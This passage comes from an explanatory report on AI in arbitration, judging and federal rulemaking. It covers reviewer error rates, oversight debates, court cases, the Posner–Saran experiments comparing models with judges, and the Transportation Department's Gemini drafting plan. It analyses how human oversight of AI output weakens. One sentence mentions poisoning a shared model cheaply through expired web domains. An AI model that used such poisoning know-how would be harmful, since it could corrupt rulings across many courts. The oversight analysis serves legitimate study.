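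At the fifth step of the Association's procedure, the arbitrator has the parties' documents and comments but no proposed result, so she could record a provisional decision before the system writes one. She would have to base it on the documents themselves, because the summary may already have influenced her. But reading the file and reaching a decision is much of the work that the service is supposed to save.

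### What happens when reviewers catch fewer errors

Suppose that 5% of drafts contain a material error, meaning one that changes who wins or how much they get. If reviewers catch 80% of these errors and introduce none of their own, the share of wrong awards is

0.05 × (1 − 0.80) = 0.01,

or 1%. Now suppose that after a year of good drafts the reviewers trust the system more and catch only 40%. The share becomes

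0.05 × (1 − 0.40) = 0.03,

or 3%. The system is as good as it was, but the parties get three times as many wrong awards.

| For every 1,000 drafts | Reviewers catch 80% | Reviewers catch 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts with a material error | 50 | 50 |
| Errors that reviewers correct | 40 | 20 |
| Wrong awards that reviewers sign | 10 | 30 |

Anyone monitoring the service could misread the middle row. Reviewers correct 20 drafts instead of 40, the same drop the Association would see if the system produced half as many faulty drafts. To tell the two cases apart, the Association could put known errors into some test drafts and count how many the reviewers find. Airports test baggage screeners similarly, by inserting images of weapons into X-ray pictures.

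These percentages are invented, but the growth of trust is plausible. *Trust in Legal AI Grows with Experience* (American Arbitration Association, 2026) reports survey results showing that arbitration professionals who regularly use AI trust it significantly more than those who don't. The survey doesn't show that using AI causes trust, since people who already trust AI may use it more. Nor does it show that regular users check its work less. Greater trust can also be justified. If the share of faulty drafts fell from 5% to about 1.7% and reviewers caught only 40% of them, no more than 1% of the awards they signed would be wrong.

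A 3% error rate is not by itself a reason to reject the service. Human arbitrators also make mistakes, and nobody knows how often they do so in small construction cases, though experiments that compare models with judges are relevant. But mistakes in arbitration are hard to correct. After an award, the arbitrator can usually fix only slips such as typing or arithmetic errors and may not decide the merits again, according to Mondaq's *AI In Arbitration*.

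### Ben Green's objection to human oversight

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, argues that requiring human review can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and found that people mostly can't perform the required oversight. The policies still make flawed systems easier to adopt, because the promise of human review reassures people and shifts blame from the institution and its supplier to the person who signs.

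The error example shows how the second fault could occur. Suppose two companies would refuse a system that gets 5% of awards wrong, but accept it because they expect a reviewer to reduce the error rate to 1%. If the reviewer reduces it only to 3%, the expectation of review has led the companies to accept a risk they would have declined.

Under Green's proposal, an agency would have to justify using an algorithm and produce evidence that the planned oversight works before using it, and the public would then review that case. The Association is a private body and its customers can refuse, so they need public approval less than citizens do. But the demand for evidence fits the Association well. Its launch announcement, *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025), presents human oversight as "safeguarding trust, transparency, and due process" but gives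 no measure of how many errors the reviewers catch.

Critics of Green's position can point out that reviewers do more than find errors. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists several other roles, including taking responsibility, protecting the dignity of the people affected and slowing a process down. An arbitrator who catches few mistakes still gives the parties someone to address and to blame. This reply is sound, but it doesn't help an institution that has advertised its reviewers as a guarantee of accuracy. *Humans in the Loop* also warns that the human may be there only to absorb the blame.

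Johann Laux accepts much of the evidence but concludes instead, in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023), that institutions should assume overseers will fail and organise the work accordingly, for example by having several people decide together and by making the overseers accountable. He also distinguishes a person who takes part in making a decision from one who only corrects it. The Association's arbitrator legally takes part in making the decision, since there is no award without her, but the order of the steps pushes her towards only correcting it.

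Laux's approach seems more useful for small commercial disputes because it gives the Association options other than closing the service. The Association could have a second arbitrator decide a sample of cases without seeing the drafts, then compare the results. Green would presumably want to see that comparison before the service opened to consumers, and he would be right, because consumers are the least able to refuse it.

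### Can the losing side have the award set aside?

A losing party may argue that the arbitrator never decided the case. Under the Federal Arbitration Act, an American court can set aside an award only on narrow grounds, such as the arbitrator's bias, misconduct or exceeding of her powers, and it generally can't examine her reasoning.

*LaPaglia v. Valve* was the first American case to raise the argument about AI. LaPaglia, a consumer, brought a claim against Valve, the company behind the game shop Steam. An arbitrator under the Association's ordinary procedure ruled for Valve in January 2025. According to SVAMC's *US Court Considered whether to Vacate an Award*, the 29-page award came 15 days after the last written arguments, over the Christmas holidays. That April, LaPaglia asked a federal court in California to set the award aside, alleging that the arbitrator had mentioned using ChatGPT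 to write an article and had wanted to finish before a trip.

LaPaglia also cited the award itself as evidence in his petition, which The Volokh Conspiracy's *Iffy Claim* (2025) quotes. The award mentioned horror content on the game platform Roblox and a partnership that Sony and Microsoft had formed "just last year", and LaPaglia said nothing in the record supported either statement. His lawyer's clerk also asked ChatGPT whether a person had written the Roblox paragraph, and it answered that AI probably had.

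ChatGPT's answer is almost no evidence, because a chatbot can't reliably recognise generated text. The unsupported statements are better evidence, but they have other explanations. Sony and Microsoft announced a partnership of this kind in 2019, so "just last year" could as easily have come from an old article the arbitrator copied as from a model. The petition was also wrong that Roblox has no horror games, since Roblox users have made many. Valve replied that LaPaglia's lawyer in the arbitration had been punished for filing AI-invented citations, and that the new petition attributed a quotation to an 1853 case that does not contain it.

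On 9 December 2025 Judge Ruth Bermudez Montenegro dismissed the petition without deciding who was right, because it raised no question of federal law and the amount in dispute did not exceed $75,000. The award therefore stands. Law360's *Lapaglia v. Valve Corporation* (2025) listed no later development by June 2026.

LaPaglia mainly argued that his agreement promised "a neutral arbitrator", which he took to mean a person who would decide the case. Companies that opt in to the AI arbitrator can't easily argue this, because they agreed to let a machine draft the award. They could still object if the human review did not take place. Amy Schmitz, a law professor, told Bloomberg Government that enforcement becomes questionable if nobody "in the loop" signs off on the award. David Horton, another law professor, doubted that an invented citation alone would be enough to overturn an award.

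Quebec's Superior Court took a stricter view when it annulled Jeanniot's award in April 2026. According to Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec*, however, the court required a breach of procedure serious enough to undermine the process, and wrong citations or help from AI do not always meet that test. The Quebec provision closely resembles one in the New York Convention, the treaty under which countries enforce foreign arbitral awards, so courts elsewhere may find the reasoning useful.

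Simson (2026), in *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions*, asks how anyone could detect too much reliance on AI without obvious signs such as Jeanniot's invented sources. In the Association's service, the losing contractor would have to show that the arbitrator signed a clean, well-argued draft without thinking about it. The platform could record how long she had the draft open and what she changed, which would reveal a two-minute review. But this record would not distinguish an arbitrator who studied the draft and agreed with it from one who left it open without reading it.

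California has gone further than the courts. Senate Bill 574, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, forbids arbitrators to delegate "any part of their decisionmaking process" to generative AI (CalMatters, *SB 574*, 2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Puri, a former judge, had warned in April that the bill would make the AI arbitrator "virtually unusable" in the state. She was writing about an earlier version, which also directed arbitrators to avoid delegating any task that could influence a decision. The legislature dropped that sentence but kept the ban on delegating decision-making.

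The Association could argue that its arbitrator delegates nothing, because the parties chose the system and she makes the decision when she reviews its draft. A critic could reply that weighing the evidence and picking a winner are parts of deciding, and the system does both before she does. Mayer Brown's *California Becomes First US State To Legislate Limits On AI Use* (2026) treats it as an open question whether party consent and human review will satisfy such laws. The Federal Arbitration Act may also limit the ban. Horton thinks a state risks conflict with the Act if it categorically prohibits AI in arbitration. Until a court rules, an arbitrator in California would be safest if she reached her own decision before opening the draft.

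## Experiments that compare AI models with judges

An arbitrator who decides a case before reading an AI-generated draft will sometimes disagree with the draft, and it won't always be obvious which is wrong. Eric Posner and Shivam Saran, of the University of Chicago Law School, studied such disagreements by giving AI models two cases that federal judges had already decided in experiments. The models followed the written law more closely than the judges did. Whether that made the models better at judging depends on why the judges departed from the law.

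### A war-crimes appeal

Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn designed the first case and gave it to federal judges at a Harvard training event. Each judge used an iPad and had 50 minutes to decide an appeal before the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The defendant, a general, had overseen the supply of ammunition, fuel and training to an armed group in the Bosnian war, knowing that it was attacking civilians. The trial court had sentenced him to 27 years for aiding and abetting the group's crimes. Spamann and Klöhn's *Online Appendix* reproduces the materials.

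The appeal concerned one point of law, whether aiding and abetting requires "specific direction", or help aimed at the crimes themselves rather than at the war effort in general. Both sides accepted that the court had to acquit him if it did. The researchers varied two things at random:

- **Precedent.** Some judges read a recent decision that expressly rejected the requirement, which supported the conviction. Others read one that described an accomplice's acts as "specifically directed" to a crime, which supported an acquittal, though the prosecution argued that the defence had taken the words out of context.
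- **Sympathy.** In one version the general was Borislav Vuković, a Serb who later chaired the United Serbia Party. In the other he was Ante Horvat, a Croat who expressed deep regret at the bloodshed and later helped to lead a reconciliation commission.

Law professors predicted that the precedent would have the stronger effect. *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2016) found that it had no detectable effect, but that judges upheld the two men's convictions at rates that differed by 45%. The judges' written reasons discussed precedent and policy and did not mention the defendant's character. With only 31 judges, a gap of 45 percentage points would amount to about seven people, so the true size of the effect is uncertain. The finding on precedent has better support, because *Judges in the Lab* (Spamann and colleagues, 2021) also found no effect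 of precedent among 299 judges from seven countries who decided a similar appeal.

Law students did the opposite. In *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (2024), Spamann and Klöhn report that the decisions of 91 students at elite American law schools were strongly associated with the precedent but not with sympathy for the defendant.

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, then gave the case to OpenAI's GPT-4o. Like the students, it was strongly affected by the precedent and not by sympathy. Tech.co's *Study*, a news article on the experiment, reports that GPT-4o followed precedent in over 90% of cases and the students in 85%, while sympathy "swayed" the judges 65% of the time. The last figure isn't comparable with the other two because each judge saw only one defendant, so nobody could observe whether a particular judge would have decided differently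 about the other.

Posner and Saran also tried to make GPT-4o behave more like the judges. They asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule, and explicitly told it to consider sympathy. It acknowledged the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant, according to *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025). The chatbot Claude drafted this summary of their paper, and the two scholars lightly edited it. The summary suggests that GPT-4o's tendency is "deeply embedded in its architecture". Failed prompts can't establish that, because further training might have changed the behaviour without changing the architecture.

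Posner offered a more plausible explanation in an April 2026 lecture described in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* Models learn from what he calls the "official story" of law, the formal reasons in published opinions. The judges in the experiment left the defendant's character out of their reasons, even though it seems to have influenced their decisions. A model trained on millions of pages of such reasons would learn that character is irrelevant.

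### A car accident

In *Law Matters–Less Than We Thought*, Klerman and Spamann (2022) gave 61 federal judges the second case, an ordinary road accident. The judges had to choose between Kansas and Nebraska law, which could determine whether a cap on damages applied. Some judges sat in an imaginary court in Wyoming, which applies the law of the place where the accident happened. Others sat in South Dakota, which applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. Lawyers call Wyoming's approach a rule because one specified fact decides the question, and South Dakota's a standard because the judge must weigh several connections.

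Judges followed the law about 77% of the time under Wyoming's rule and less than half the time under South Dakota's standard, according to the journal's abstract. Many awarded full compensation even where the law seemed to require a cap. Which side the researchers had made more sympathetic had no detectable effect. The judges generally leaned somewhat towards the injured party, and in South Dakota they tended to apply the old place-of-accident rule, as the two researchers explained in a summary for Lutzi (2023). In a 2021 draft, the researchers claimed "stronger evidence" that rules constrain judges more than standards do, but in the published version they call the evidence weak at best.

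Posner and Saran gave this case to GPT-5 in their follow-up, *Silicon Formalism* (2026). They counted any departure from the law as an error, as Klerman and Spamann had done for the judges. GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro made no errors under the rule or the standard, but some other models made errors.

| Test | Federal judges | Law students | AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| War crimes: effect of precedent | None detectable | Strong | Strong (GPT-4o) |
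| War crimes: effect of sympathy | Strong | No strong association | None found (GPT-4o) |
| Car accident: law followed under Wyoming's rule | About 77% | Not included | 100% (GPT-5) |
| Car accident: law followed under South Dakota's standard | Under 50% | Not included | 100% (GPT-5) |

A perfect score is less informative than it looks. If a model has a true error rate p, it will get n independent cases right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives, approximately,

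p ≈ 3 ÷ n

A model with no errors in 100 independent cases could still have an error rate of about 3%. Repeated runs of one car accident problem, with the states swapped, show that GPT-5 reliably solves that problem, but they are not independent cases. On a broader set of case law questions, GPT-5 scored 66.45%, according to Vals AI's *CaseLaw leaderboard*.

### Formalism and discretion

Posner and Saran call GPT-4o a formalist judge. Formalism means applying the rule regardless of what one thinks of the result. Discretion is a judge's freedom to choose where the law leaves a choice open. In a stronger sense, it is her willingness to depart from a rule for the sake of fairness.

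Other researchers look for formalism in a judge's reasons instead of the result. *Mining Legal Arguments to Study Judicial Formalism* (2025) defines formalism as giving few arguments and avoiding arguments about a law's purpose. A judge who discussed the purpose of a damages cap at length and then applied the cap would count as a formalist in Posner and Saran's experiments, but perhaps not in that study.

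The car accident shows why people disagree about whether the model's approach or the judges' is better. Suppose a woman is badly hurt when her neighbour's car leaves the road. Both live in a state with no cap on damages, but the accident happened a few miles over the border, in a state that caps compensation for pain at $250,000. Without the cap she would get $600,000. She sues in Wyoming, where the rule is to apply the law of the place where the accident happened. A program that decides as GPT-5 did applies the cap, while a judge awards the full $600,000.

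The program's answer has several advantages. Wyoming's rule is clear, and an insurer can work out in advance what it will owe. The rule gives a passenger the judge dislikes the same treatment as one he pities. The judge's award takes an extra $350,000 from the neighbour or his insurer without legal authority.

But a cap on damages is probably meant to keep insurance premiums down for drivers in the state that passed it, and neither neighbour lives there. If the car had left the road ten minutes earlier, she would have recovered her full damages. An experienced judge may see that the rule serves no purpose here, and a program that applies it anyway fails to account for that. Many American states replaced the place-of-accident rule with a standard because of results like this.

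The judges depart from Wyoming's rule, while the program departs from the usual practice of experienced judges. The experiment can be used to count these departures, but not to determine which norm should apply. In South Dakota, even the word "error" is doubtful because judges have to weigh competing considerations under the standard. Posner and Saran accept that some of the judges' "errors" there may have been legitimate discretion.

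The war-crimes case is a much weaker example of wise discretion. Horvat's regret might justify a shorter sentence, but it has no bearing on whether aiding and abetting requires specific direction. The two versions also differed in more than remorse. Horvat was a Croat who had coordinated with NATO, and Vuković had served alongside Slobodan Milošević, so American judges may have been responding to which side each man was on. Studies cited in *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) give similar grounds for suspicion, since more attractive defendants received milder outcomes and how trustworthy a defendant's face looked predicted the sentence.

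Posner and Saran nevertheless argue that "the apparent weakness of human judges is actually a strength", in a passage quoted in Norton and Rapoport's *I'll Be the Judge of That!* (2025). They write that human judges can depart from rules that would produce bad outcomes. They add that GPT-4o performed nearly the same as the students, so unless students are better judges than professionals, GPT-4o must be a worse judge than professionals. But resembling students on one measure doesn't show this, because students may lack much of what a judge needs, such as skill in running a hearing, and still be right to ignore a defendant's politics.

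Cynthia Norton, a bankruptcy judge in Missouri, told Rapoport that when the law compels a result she dislikes, she will "hold my nose and do it". She may add a footnote explaining her objection, or urge the higher court to reconsider. She also warns lawyers beforehand that they may get a ruling they will regret, and suggests that they settle. A program could write the footnote, but the warning depends on somebody seeing the problem while the parties can still avoid it.

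### How stable the answers are

A formalist judge should give the same answer when a lawyer rephrases the question. GPT-4o passed a harder version of this test in the war-crimes case, where it kept its approach despite instructions designed to change it. Results on other legal tasks are less reassuring.

In *LLMs in Court*, Paul, Boutsidis and colleagues compared GPT-4, Claude, Gemini and LLaMA on standard sets of legal questions, making small changes to the wording of the prompts. They found that both the wording changes and the choice of model materially affected the legal conclusions. The difference may be because the war-crimes file contained a precedent directly on the disputed point. A model may be more consistent when a precedent settles the question than when it has to choose between two defensible readings.

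The order of answers in a prompt can also affect how a model rates them. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* cites research that found this effect, called position bias, in models acting as judges of other material, and a 2025 study that found anchoring. In a court, position bias could favour whichever brief the clerk uploaded first. The clerk could test for it by submitting the file again with the briefs in reverse order. If the winner changed, the judge would know not to rely on either answer. Setting the program to choose the most likely word every time would not solve the problem, because that makes it repeat its answer when the text is identical, not when the same facts appear in a different order.

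Telling a model what kind of person is deciding also affects its decisions. In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (Wu 2026), 20 models played jurors with assigned political outlooks and made 432,000 decisions. The assigned ideology strongly affected how severe the verdicts were. Emotional pleas by the defendant sometimes worked against him, perhaps because the simulated jurors treated them as signs of guilt. So the finding that sympathy did not affect GPT-4o's decisions doesn't apply to every model and role.

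Updating a model can also make it less accurate. On Vals AI's leaderboard, GPT-5 scored 66.45%, GPT-5.1 scored 73.42% and GPT-5.2 scored 66.02%. A court that switched from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 would have lost 7.4 percentage points of accuracy, so on 1,000 such questions at least 74 answers would have gone from right to wrong. The number could be higher, since answers that went from wrong to right would have offset some of the losses. For the same reason, GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 may disagree on many questions despite their nearly equal scores. Whether a litigant wins could therefore depend on whether her case is decided before or after an update.

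Companies' models also differ on questions where lawyers have long disagreed, such as whether a contract is a promise that people ought to keep or an option to perform or pay damages. Rizner's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* reports differences between models on breach of contract and concludes that choosing a model "is now an exercise of legal judgment". Rizner works for Filevine, which sells legal software, but the conclusion gives a court a reason to be more careful about what it buys.

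The differences also weaken the claim that models could make judging more objective. One federal appeals judge asked a model whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. Supporters of this method hope that a model can supply evidence of what ordinary people mean by a word, leaving less to a judge's own preferences. Pruss and Allen reject that claim in *Against AI Jurisprudence*. At the least, the judge still chooses the model and the wording of the question, and both choices could affect the answer.

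### When many courts use the same model

If every court used one model, litigants would no longer get different answers from different programs, but mistakes would spread differently. Suppose a statute requires a landlord to give "written notice", and 1,000 cases in a year depend on whether an email is enough. Suppose any judge working alone has a 5% chance of misreading the statute. The expected number of wrong rulings is 50. If the judges err independently, the actual number will usually be between about 36 and 64.

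Now suppose that one model decides every case and also has a 5% chance of having the wrong reading. The expected number is still 50, but there will never be 50 wrong rulings. There will be none, with probability 95%, or 1,000. For errors with correlation ρ between any two cases, the variance in the total is

variance = n × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1) × ρ]

With n = 1,000 and p = 0.05, the standard deviation is about 7 when ρ is 0 and about 218 when ρ is 1. Real cases would fall between these extremes because their facts and wording differ.

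Correlated errors also remove much of the value of a second opinion. If three judges each err independently in 5% of cases, a majority will be wrong in only 0.7%. Three copies of a model with the same error rate will still be wrong in 5% if they always agree. An appeals court that consulted the same model as the trial court would tend to confirm the trial court's mistakes.

Disagreement among judges also shows where the law is unclear. When some courts accept emailed notice and others reject it, lawyers see the conflict and a higher court can settle it. A thousand identical rulings from an AI model would look like settled law, even if they were wrong. But once somebody finds the error, one correction can fix every future case. Past cases would still need reopening, and by then some tenants would have moved out.

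Using several companies' models helps only if they make different mistakes. UNC School of Law's *AI Jury Finds Teen Not Guilty in Mock Trial* describes a mock trial in which ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all voted to acquit a teenager for lack of evidence that he shared the others' criminal intent. The judge in the real case had convicted him quickly, and an appeals court had upheld the conviction. The models may have been right, but they had probably learned from much of the same text, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three people who reasoned separately.

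A model shared by many courts is also a more attractive target for manipulation, because planting a false fact in it would be much easier than bribing judges in a thousand courts. A panellist quoted in Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT Replace Judges?* described research by Google suggesting that someone could do this by spending as little as $60 on expired web domains and filling them with misleading material.

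In sentencing, being close to the average judge does not guarantee accuracy. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compared models' sentences with the average of the judges' sentences for the same cases. Every model deviated less from that average than the judges did, which the study takes as a sign that well-prompted models can be more accurate. To see why this doesn't always follow, suppose three judges would give 2, 4 and 6 years, an average of 4, and a model gives 3. The model is 1 year from the average, while the judges are 1.3 years from it on average. But if the right sentence is 6 years, the model is wrong by 3 years and the judges by an average of only 2. The study does provide evidence that models could make sentences depend less on which judge a defendant gets. However, if judges as a group are too harsh on some kind of defendant, a model that matched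 their average would be too harsh on those defendants every time.

One alternative is to preserve the differences between judges. *The Judge Variable* (2025) describes training separate models on the past decisions of individual judges, to study how far outcomes depend on the judge. A court could use such models to find cases in which its judges would probably disagree, and give those cases more attention. If it used them to decide cases, the outcome would again depend on which judge's model was used, and the models would reproduce each judge's prejudices.

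### Whether people find AI judges fair

*Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), by Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia, reports two experiments in which laypeople rated the fairness of legal proceedings led by a human judge or an AI judge. They rated the human-led proceedings as fairer when everything else was equal. The gap narrowed when the AI judge held a hearing and when people could understand how it reached its decision.

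These results suggest that part of the objection to AI judges is about how they treat people, which a court could improve. A person may think it fairer to get a hearing and a clear explanation from a program than to have a human judge reject her claim on paper without comment. Norton and Rapoport's conversation supports the idea that being heard matters, since Norton's training as a judge included making parties feel heard.

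But a hearing held by a program could also make people feel heard even if their words had no effect on the outcome. An institution could then raise its fairness ratings without becoming fairer. The word "fair" is also ambiguous in surveys. Advocate's *Courts will use AI to decide cases. Then what?* divides judicial fairness into several parts, including accuracy and fidelity, some of which conflict. A respondent who thinks first of accuracy might approve of GPT-5's perfect record in the car-accident case, while one who cares about mercy might find it alarming.

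The people in such experiments also read about somebody else's dispute. A tenant who has just lost her home may judge a program more harshly than an observer would, or may resent a human judge just as much. Ratings can't settle whether people have a right to a human decision, because a popular procedure can still wrong someone. Posner wants human judges in close cases for a reason largely unrelated to accuracy. According to the University of Chicago Law School's account of his lecture, he would have a person toss the coin when a case could go either way, so that people could argue over the result.

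### What the simulated cases leave out

The judges in both experiments worked from a fixed set of documents. The parties had already agreed on the facts of the war-crimes case, so nobody had to decide whether a witness was lying, which papers were missing or what to ask next. Norton says she often expects to rule one way and changes her mind after hearing the evidence, but neither experiment gave a judge or a model the chance to do that.

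The conditions may have made the judges look less careful than they are. They had 50 minutes, no clerks and an unfamiliar body of law in the war-crimes case. Nobody would appeal against their decisions, and a judge who expected an appeals court to check her reasoning might have followed the precedent more closely. The judges also had long documents to read on their iPads, including the full trial judgment, whereas Norton and Rapoport describe the materials in Posner and Saran's study as containing summaries of the lower court's opinion and the statute. The models may have had another advantage. Spamann and his colleagues published both experiments before OpenAI released GPT-4o and GPT-5, so the training text might have included discussions of the correct answers.

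Holste and Spamann (2025), in *Experimental Investigations of Judicial Decision-Making*, argue that we can plausibly learn about real judging only from highly realistic experiments, in particular ones with real judges. These two experiments are among the better ones by that standard. But they could not reproduce the knowledge that a real man would spend 27 years in prison. That knowledge might make a judge more careful about the law or more willing to bend it, and the experiments can't show which.

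Even if a model's outcomes matched a judge's perfectly, the comparison would not measure everything a court does. *Observing the Effects of Automating the Judicial System with Behavioral Equivalence* questions the assumption that a court's only relevant products are its decisions and the reasons for them. For example, Norton's warnings to lawyers lead some people to settle, and those cases never produce a judgment to compare with a model's.

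A court could get better evidence by having a model decide real cases alongside the judge, with its answers sealed until the judge had ruled. Researchers could then compare the model's answers with the judge's rulings in cases that went to appeal, where the result would be reviewed by judges who had not seen the model's answer or reasons. Appeals are a biased sample, since parties mostly bring them when they have money or a strong complaint. But the cases would involve disputed facts and real witnesses, and the judge would know that her order bound someone.

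## Governments that draft rules and laws with AI

Some governments want to use generative AI to draft laws and regulations. In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to write regulations with its own version of Google's Gemini. The report drew on internal records and interviews with six employees. The department's rules cover aircraft, gas pipelines and trains that carry toxic chemicals, so a badly drafted rule can kill people.

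### The Transportation Department's plan

More than 100 employees attended a demonstration in December 2025. One of them recalled the presenter saying that Gemini could do 80 to 90% of the work of writing regulations and staff could do the rest. The presenter asked the audience for a topic and typed keywords into Gemini, which produced something like a notice of proposed rulemaking, the document in which an agency announces a rule it intends to make. One employee noticed that it seemed to lack the legally binding part, the text that would go into the Code of Federal Regulations. The presenter reportedly called most of what goes into a preamble, the explanation that comes before a rule, "word salad".

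At a meeting in January, the department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, said Gemini should take no more than 20 minutes to produce a first draft. He wanted a complete draft ready for the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, which reviews regulations for the White House, within 30 days of the original idea. According to notes of the meeting, Zerzan said the department did not need a perfect rule or even a very good one, adding, "We want good enough," and "We're flooding the zone."

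A "good enough" standard can be sensible, because a department that waits for a perfect pipeline rule leaves the old one in force, and the old one may be worse. But Zerzan also wanted more rules, which would leave less time to check each one. A lawyer with 160 hours a month for reviewing drafts could spend 80 hours on each of two drafts, but only eight on each of 20. The department also has fewer people to check drafts. It has had a net loss of nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees since President Trump returned to office, including more than 100 lawyers. Jordan Ascher, a lawyer at the policy group Governing for Impact, argues in *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026) that the staff's capacity to review should limit how much an agency uses these models.

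Several employees objected to the plan. They said that writing a safety rule takes knowledge of the subject, the statutes, the existing regulations and the case law, and that mistakes could lead to lawsuits, injuries or deaths. Mike Horton, the department's former acting chief AI officer, compared the plan to "having a high school intern that's doing your rulemaking". The presenter said staff would catch any hallucinations, which one employee took to mean that their job would be to "proofread this machine product". Proofreaders might not notice if a draft left out a safety test.

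The department did not respond to ProPublica. Zerzan had called the department "the first agency that is fully enabled to use AI to draft rules". But two senior technology officials in the administration doubted that it was leading anything, and one called the claim "very much a marketing thing".

### What has happened since

A staff member briefed on the matter told ProPublica that the department had already used AI to draft a Federal Aviation Administration rule, which was still unpublished in January 2026. ProPublica's report linked no other rule to the plan. The rule would be hard to recognise as AI-drafted once published, because published rules look much the same whoever drafted them. A source quoted by FedScoop made the same point about a similar tool at the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD). The Federal Register, the government's journal of rules and notices, does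 not show whether that tool's recommendations led to any change.

By August 2026 the Transportation Department was also using agentic AI to sort public comments and detect their sentiment, according to Stephen Lee's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026). Agentic AI is software that carries out several steps on its own.

A U.S. Department of Transportation (2026) AI policy dated 26 August 2026 partly answers the staff's objections by requiring a "qualified and responsible" employee to review and validate AI results used in a final document. It is unclear whether the policy is in force, because its effective date still reads "JULY XX, 2026". The policy sets no minimum review time and doesn't require anyone to measure how many errors reviewers catch. Ben Green would want that evidence before an agency relied on reviewers.

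The same policy requires the department to destroy prompts and outputs after seven days. Employees must first move anything that counts as an official record into a separate system, so someone has to decide within a week which prompts a court might later want to see.

### What an American agency owes the public

Congress gives agencies the power to make binding rules, but the Administrative Procedure Act generally requires them to publish each proposal, consider the public's comments and explain the final rule. Officials generally have to write a new rule even to repeal an old one, and the process typically takes a year, according to Government Executive (2025). A court can set aside the finished rule as "arbitrary" or "capricious" if the agency relied on factors Congress did not intend, ignored an important part of the problem or gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence (Ascher,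 *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans*, 2026).

An agency owes reasons to everyone its rule will bind, not mainly to the parties in a case, as a judge does. Voters did not elect the officials who write the rule, so the exchange of proposals, comments and reasons partly takes the place of a legislature's debates and votes.

Suppose the Transportation Department requires gas pipeline operators to fit automatic shut-off valves within two years, and the rule is sound because the valves would save lives and operators could meet the deadline. An AI-generated preamble could still fail at each stage.

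| Stage | What the agency owes | How the preamble or its record could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Notice of the rule and the studies behind it | It cites a survey of valve makers that does not exist, so nobody can check it |
| Comments | An answer to each significant point | It overlooks a rural operator's objection that crews cannot reach its lines in winter |
| Final rule | Reasons that connect the evidence to the choice | It says two years gives valve makers time to expand, but officials picked two years to match another deadline |
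| Court review | A record that supports the reasons | The agency cannot show that anyone studied how fast makers could expand |

The false reason for the deadline is the hardest fault to notice, because it sounds sensible. Under *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), a court judges an agency's decision by the reasons the agency gave at the time, so the department's lawyers could not defend the rule by giving the court the real reason later. If a challenger showed that nobody had studied the supply of valves, the court might send the rule back, and people living beside pipelines would wait longer for protection. Americans for Prosperity Foundation wants more deregulation, and its *Trump Administration Using AI to Speed Up Deregulatory Effort After Loper Bright* supports using AI to find outdated rules, but warns that a court could reject a final rule that contains errors, even minor ones that are easy to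 correct.

Ascher also argues that an agency may break the law if it only proofreads a rule that AI generated. He argues that the agency has a duty to weigh the evidence and comments itself, and that a good text doesn't prove it did. He calls these arguments reasonable but untested. American courts, following *United States v. Morgan* (1941), are reluctant to question officials about how they reached a decision, so a challenger would need other evidence, such as the meeting notes ProPublica saw. In a post on the administrative law blog Notice & Comment, Ascher suggests that people who comment on a proposed rule include arguments for disclosing any use of AI, since the agency would probably have to reply to those arguments with reasons.

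In Government Executive's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (2026), Lauren McFerran, who directs a technology institute for the American trade union federation AFL-CIO, says that a court may also struggle to review reasoning that came out of a "black box". How serious this is depends on the task. If Gemini drafts an argument and an official checks every step against the evidence, a court can review the argument without knowing how Gemini produced it. But if a program sorts 100,000 comments and nobody reads them, the agency can't properly explain the sorting.

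### Whether a program can read the comments

Missing a single important objection can be enough for a court to overturn a rule. Suppose the comments on the valve rule raise 40 significant points, and a program finds each one with probability 0.98, independently of the others. The chance that it finds all 40 is

0.98⁴⁰ ≈ 0.45,

so it would probably miss at least one. An organised campaign repeats its point thousands of times, and a program is unlikely to overlook it. The point most at risk is one that a single engineer makes once.

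Sorting comments by sentiment could also hide a commenter's specific objection. Lee reports that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses a generative tool to classify each commenter as supporting, opposing or neutral about a proposal. An engineer might write that she supports a proposed valve rule but that one common valve freezes open in cold weather. The tool would count her as a supporter, and officials who read only the totals would not learn about the valve.

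The existing system does not set a high standard. Notice & Comment points out that agencies do much of the work of finalising a rule before the public sees it, and often hire contractors to read and summarise comments. Many commenters write mainly to preserve arguments for a later lawsuit. Cary Coglianese, who studies regulation at the University of Pennsylvania, remembers contractors photocopying comments, cutting them up and sorting the pieces by hand. He thinks software now does this quickly and "rather effectively".

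Ascher suggests that an agency could test its tool by running it on the comments from past rulemakings and comparing the summaries with what its own staff found at the time. If checking a new summary properly would take as long as reading the comments, he thinks the agency may have to do without the tool.

### Small changes across many rules

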